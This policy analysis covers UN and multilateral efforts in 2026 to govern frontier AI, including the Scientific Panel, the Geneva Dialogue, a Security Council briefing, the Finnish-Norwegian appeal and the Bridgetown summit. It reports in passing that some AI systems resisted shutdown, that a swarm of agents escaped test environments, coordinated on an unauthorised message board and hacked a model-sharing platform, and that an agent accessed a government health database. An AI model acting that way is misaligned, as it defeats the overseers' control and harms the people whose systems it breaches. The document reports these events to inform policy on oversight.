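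India has the strongest position among the NAM members. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, a sign of how much it wanted to attract them before its competitors did. A ban in India would hurt a developer's growth plans but leave most of its current income intact. It would also take tools away from Indian programmers, students and exporters, some of whom would switch to a Chinese model or get around the block. The broad trade restrictions in the proposed middle-power treaty would multiply both the pressure and the harm to Indian users.

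Governments can use public purchasing with less disruption. India, Brazil and Indonesia could agree to buy AI services only from developers that let independent experts test their models and that report serious accidents to every customer government. They could extend the reporting duty to accidents during training, to cover dangers that arise before a product goes on sale. Compliance would cost a developer far less than a pause. The governments could begin with new contracts, so that no hospital or school would lose a service it already used.

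## Whether United Nations talks have reached the dangers of advanced AI

Governments can also use the United Nations to call for independent tests and accident reports, and some did in the second half of 2026. UN scientists warned in July that nobody can guarantee human control over advanced AI. The Security Council discussed that danger in September, and a summit in Barbados called in November for a common way of managing it. UN talks have reached the subject, though mostly outside the yearly meeting that governments created to discuss AI, and they have not yet produced obligations for any developer.

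### How the UN chose its scientists

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Three UN bodies (the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office) reviewed the applications, and António Guterres then sent the General Assembly a list with experts from all five of the UN's regional groups. The list included two experts each from the United States and China, the most the Panel's rules allow from any country.

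The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US delegate argued that the Panel went well beyond the UN's mandate. America's main allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia, and no member of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) voted against. But 72 states did not vote, so the result is better evidence that the United States was isolated than that other states were enthusiastic.

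The Panel started work despite American opposition, but that opposition may still limit what its experts learn. They cannot require developers to give them information, and most of the leading developers are American. Those companies are free to talk to the Panel, but the US government has given them no reason to do so.

The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, come from different parts of the AI debate. Bengio has warned for years about losing control of AI. Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, is known for her work on disinformation.

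### What the Panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the Panel's job as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". Negotiators had removed the words "scientific consensus" from the Global Digital Compact in 2024, so the Panel read its mandate more broadly than some governments probably intended.

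"There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," they wrote, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. They found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that governments need solid evidence to regulate AI well, but the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. A government that waits for proof of a danger may get it only after the harm has happened.

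The assessment covered more than severe risk. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the assessment's evidence on human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, stressed inequality, saying in a United Nations press release that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

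The Panel can also publish short briefs on particular subjects between its main reports. One, published as the General Assembly opened in September, was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, reports that the brief described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

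Governments had removed the Panel's early-warning role from the Compact in 2024, and this brief partly made up for the loss, because the experts responded to a particular accident without waiting for their next annual report. The brief came about two months after the accident, which was too late for a warning, though still useful for learning lessons. The experts could warn people in time only if they heard of an accident within hours or days, and developers are not required to report accidents to them.

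In another brief, published on 22 November and focused on capacity building, the experts recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. This is one of the few proposals that serve both sides of the UN debate. For example, a health ministry in Senegal would learn whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Wolof, and the developer would learn whether its safeguards work in that language.

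### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had spent six months consulting governments and others. Tammsaar hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online (2026), a South African trade publication. He was referring to the 1945 San Francisco conference, where delegates wrote the UN Charter.

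More than 3,000 people from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Two other large UN technology events took place in Geneva that week, so the higher count may include some of their visitors.

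By either count, attendance was far wider than at any of the AI summits. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Taken literally, that figure must be too high, since nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, which adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but it is close to the UN advisory body's count of 118 states that had joined none of seven major initiatives. For many of those governments, Geneva was probably the first serious international meeting on AI.

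The programme had four themes: the opportunities and wider effects of AI, bridging AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The Panel had one hour to present its findings, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments had three and a half hours for statements over two days, but 163 delegations speaking for three minutes each would have needed more than eight. The sessions on opportunities and on bridging divides ran at the same time, so an official attending alone had to miss one.

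Guterres used the meeting to announce four initiatives:

- a pledge on child safety
- a network for cooperation on capacity building
- a Global Fund for AI
- a scheme to make AI's environmental effects more transparent

None of them was about dangerous capabilities or loss of control, even though the Panel had published its warning five days earlier. The UN already does a great deal of capacity building. UN officials told the meeting that they had found 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 involved more than one body, which suggests that countries looking for help would gain from better coordination as well as more money.

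The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. CADE lists its recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and cooperation among governments and others. The list does not include loss of control or any other danger particular to frontier AI, though a few speakers may have raised such dangers, and safety was one of the four official themes. Access and capacity clearly had much more support among the delegations. The co-chairs reported calls for investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries could build and govern AI as well as use it.

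### How participants from developing countries saw it

Some attendees from poorer countries were not satisfied with the Dialogue. Santosh Sidgel, who runs Digital Rights Nepal, a non-profit in Kathmandu, attended with outside funding. In *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, Sidgel (2026) called the Dialogue important and useful and noticed broad agreement that the world needs a framework for governing AI. But he thought the realities of developing countries received comparatively little attention, as did Indigenous communities, people with disabilities and the environment. Nepal scores 0.68 out of 100 for the maturity of its AI sector in one index he cites, and a country in that position has trouble even judging what a foreign system might do to its people.

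The South Centre, the developing countries' research organisation, made a more practical complaint in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asked governments to carry out what they had already promised, with financing and measurable progress.

People worried about catastrophe and people worried about exclusion could both say that the Dialogue neglected their subject, probably because of its format. With four broad themes, two days and no negotiated text, it could mention almost everything but had little time to discuss any of it in depth.

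Sidgel advised developing countries to agree on common positions before the next Dialogue in May 2027. The NAM and the G77 exist to do this kind of work, but neither has yet produced a position on frontier AI.

### The Security Council takes up loss of control

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches when the General Assembly opened its new session in September, up from five speeches four years earlier. Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality.

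On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which presided over the Council that month, called the meeting and sent its foreign minister to chair it. French officials argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. On that argument, civilian models would fall within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Compact's limit to "non-military" AI does not affect that responsibility.

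Events helped the French case. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Guterres warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can order all UN members to act, but it did not do so at this meeting. The meeting was a briefing, at which members make statements and need not adopt anything. The United States and China could each veto any binding text. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position as the opposite.

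NAM members held seven of the Security Council's 15 seats in 2026: Bahrain, Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. A resolution needs nine votes, so the seven could together have blocked any text they considered unfair, but they would have needed at least two more votes to pass one. They would need a common position to do either, and Pakistan spoke only for its own government when it warned the Council against "gatekeeping".

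### What Finland and Norway asked for

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short appeal to companies and governments. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had evaded safeguards during tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It makes three requests:

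1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to each other, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

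The last request goes further than the UN's advisory body, which considered an international AI agency in 2024 and decided against proposing one, though the word "explore" commits nobody to much.

News reports differ on how many countries signed the appeal. The published list has 22 names, but it represents 20 countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (The Hague Insider, 2026) is consistent with the list if the Commission is counted as a country. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries plus the Commission, which is one country too many for the original list, unless another had joined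 by the next day. The appeal stayed open, and 32 states had signed by 20 November.

Five of the first 20 countries to support a Nordic initiative on safety belong to the NAM: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, also among the 20, is a NAM observer. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had also joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so membership of the Shanghai-based body did not prevent them from supporting the initiative.

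The Emirati signature stands out because organisations there train their own large models. Two Gulf governments have now accepted independent evaluation, at least in principle, though governments in the region had looked likely to resist inspection of their developers. India, the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan did not sign at the launch, so no country with a leading frontier developer was among the first signatories.

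The signatories asked for testing before release, but that would not have covered the accident in July, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them. In the Paris Call of November, developers addressed that danger more directly by promising a way to shut models down during training and internal use.

### The summit in Barbados

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Barbados, which has about 280,000 people and no frontier AI company, became the first NAM member to hold an international summit mainly about the safety of advanced AI. India, another member, had hosted an AI summit in February, but it was about access.

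Before the meeting, the UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Ministers from Finland and Norway and members of the Scientific Panel were due to attend. The organisers kept military AI off the agenda and devoted one roundtable to access, inclusion and languages.

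The UN planned no negotiated text. Instead, Guterres issued a call at the end for member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He listed its contents in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and he wanted governments to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It overlaps a good deal with the Finnish and Norwegian appeal:

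| Subject | Finland and Norway | Bridgetown |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release | Common approaches to testing |
| Outside evaluation | Independent experts with enough access | Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models |
| Accidents | Governments share reports of serious incidents | More openness about serious incidents and near misses |
| International body | Explore a new institution | Independent oversight, with no body named |
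| Help for poorer countries | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation | Support in applying the framework, and shared regional computing |
| Form | Open for leaders to sign | Call issued by the summit |

Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Bridgetown differed from the appeal mainly in dropping the word "mandatory" and offering more to developing countries. The summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. These pools would be far too small to train a frontier model, so they would not add to the danger the rest of the framework is meant to reduce.

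Before the summit, Gill described the framework as something countries would use to build their own safety institutions, not as a treaty or regulation. Many countries are far from having such institutions. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

The host's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more demanding. In an interview, she agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said the switch "has to be a condition of the sale".

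A right to disconnect would protect Barbados from a faulty system in its own hospitals or tax office. It would not stop an agent that attacks the bank from a server abroad, since the attacker would not need a Barbadian customer's account. A demand for payment would cover that case, but a Barbadian court would struggle to collect from a company with no property on the island. Both demands would be more realistic if larger countries wrote them into their own contracts and laws.

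### How Washington, Beijing and the companies responded

The United States was due to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and Chinese experts were also due to attend. This was a small step for the US government, which had voted against the Scientific Panel in February. But the report of the outcome by Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no promise from either country. The call is closer to China's stated position on the UN's role than to that of the United States, so China could support the framework with little political difficulty, at least until someone proposed independent evaluations of Chinese models.

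Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit by video that in some ways AI was "moving faster than the speed of safety". He also wanted AI to spread faster, especially in the Global South. These views are compatible if developers take longer to test new frontier models while older, safer ones spread faster. Both views also suit Microsoft's business, since it sells AI services in developing countries.

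President Emmanuel Macron, also by video, made the most practical proposal for enforcement. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a country's market. By then, he said, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, up from nine governments and nine companies two weeks earlier. If those 18 governments did what Macron proposed, a developer that refused would lose access to their markets. None of them is known to have adopted such a rule.

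### Objections to relying on the UN

Nothing the UN produced on civilian AI in 2026 is binding, but voluntary texts sometimes become law. American and European legislators copied the OECD's definition of an AI system, and a shared list of tests could spread in the same way. However, governments would face much more lobbying over tests, which can delay a product, than over a definition, which costs companies almost nothing.

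The UN is also slow. Governments promised the Dialogue in September 2024 but held its first meeting 22 months later, and developers released several generations of models in between. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to including every country, which gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the least willing countries will accept. Smaller groups inside the UN move faster. Finland and Norway's group grew from 20 countries to 32 in two months because they asked only willing countries to join, and the Panel's scientists wrote about the July accident without asking governments to approve the wording.

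American opposition is the most serious of these problems. A majority can outvote the United States in the General Assembly, as it did over the Panel, but cannot make it regulate its companies. But the companies can act before their government does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although Washington did not. They might also accept common tests from a UN framework, particularly if customers asked for them. This works only while Washington tolerates it, and the order to Anthropic in June showed how quickly it can intervene.

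Critics who care most about catastrophe also complain that the UN's agenda is too crowded. The Geneva meeting is evidence for this, as the money and new projects went to subjects other than catastrophe. Mottley replied at Bridgetown that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people from it. Her argument is convincing for faulty products and cyberattacks, where local knowledge and response teams make a real difference. It is less convincing for a model that escapes from its developer abroad, since skilled officials in Bridgetown could limit the damage but not prevent the escape.

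Even so, the crowded agenda may be necessary to win support. Barbados and Kenya have more reason to put diplomatic effort into frontier AI if the same text brings them testing skills and computing power. A UN meeting about loss of control alone would probably attract few countries beyond those that signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

### What the New York meeting could decide

The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are to work towards "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The meeting cannot impose rules or change the Panel's mandate, which belongs to the General Assembly. It could still prepare several decisions on frontier AI:

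- **What counts as a serious incident.** Neither the United States and China nor the UN has published a definition. A common one would let governments and companies report comparable events, and would be useful whatever they later agreed on limits.
- **How to compare tests.** At Bridgetown, Guterres asked for comparable evaluations and shared terms. The Panel could advise on these without telling governments what to do.
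- **Whether to start on the framework.** His one-year deadline runs out in November 2027, so a government that takes it seriously would need to have a draft on the table by May.
- **A faster warning role for the Panel.** Delegations could agree to seek this when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact.

The definition of an incident has the best chance of being agreed, because it would not require anyone to slow down or open a laboratory to inspection. American officials already have a reason to want one for their own channel with Beijing. An institution to verify compliance has the worst chance, since Kratsios's statement to the Security Council all but rules out American support.

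Much depends on what governments do before the talks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may care less about the deadline. The 32 states behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal could turn its three requests into draft wording. The NAM members among them could then take that draft to the movement's Coordinating Bureau in New York, which Uganda still chairs. If the United States refused to join a common understanding, the co-chairs could record in their summary which governments supported it. Those governments could then use the same tests and incident reports among themselves and ask developers to adopt them.
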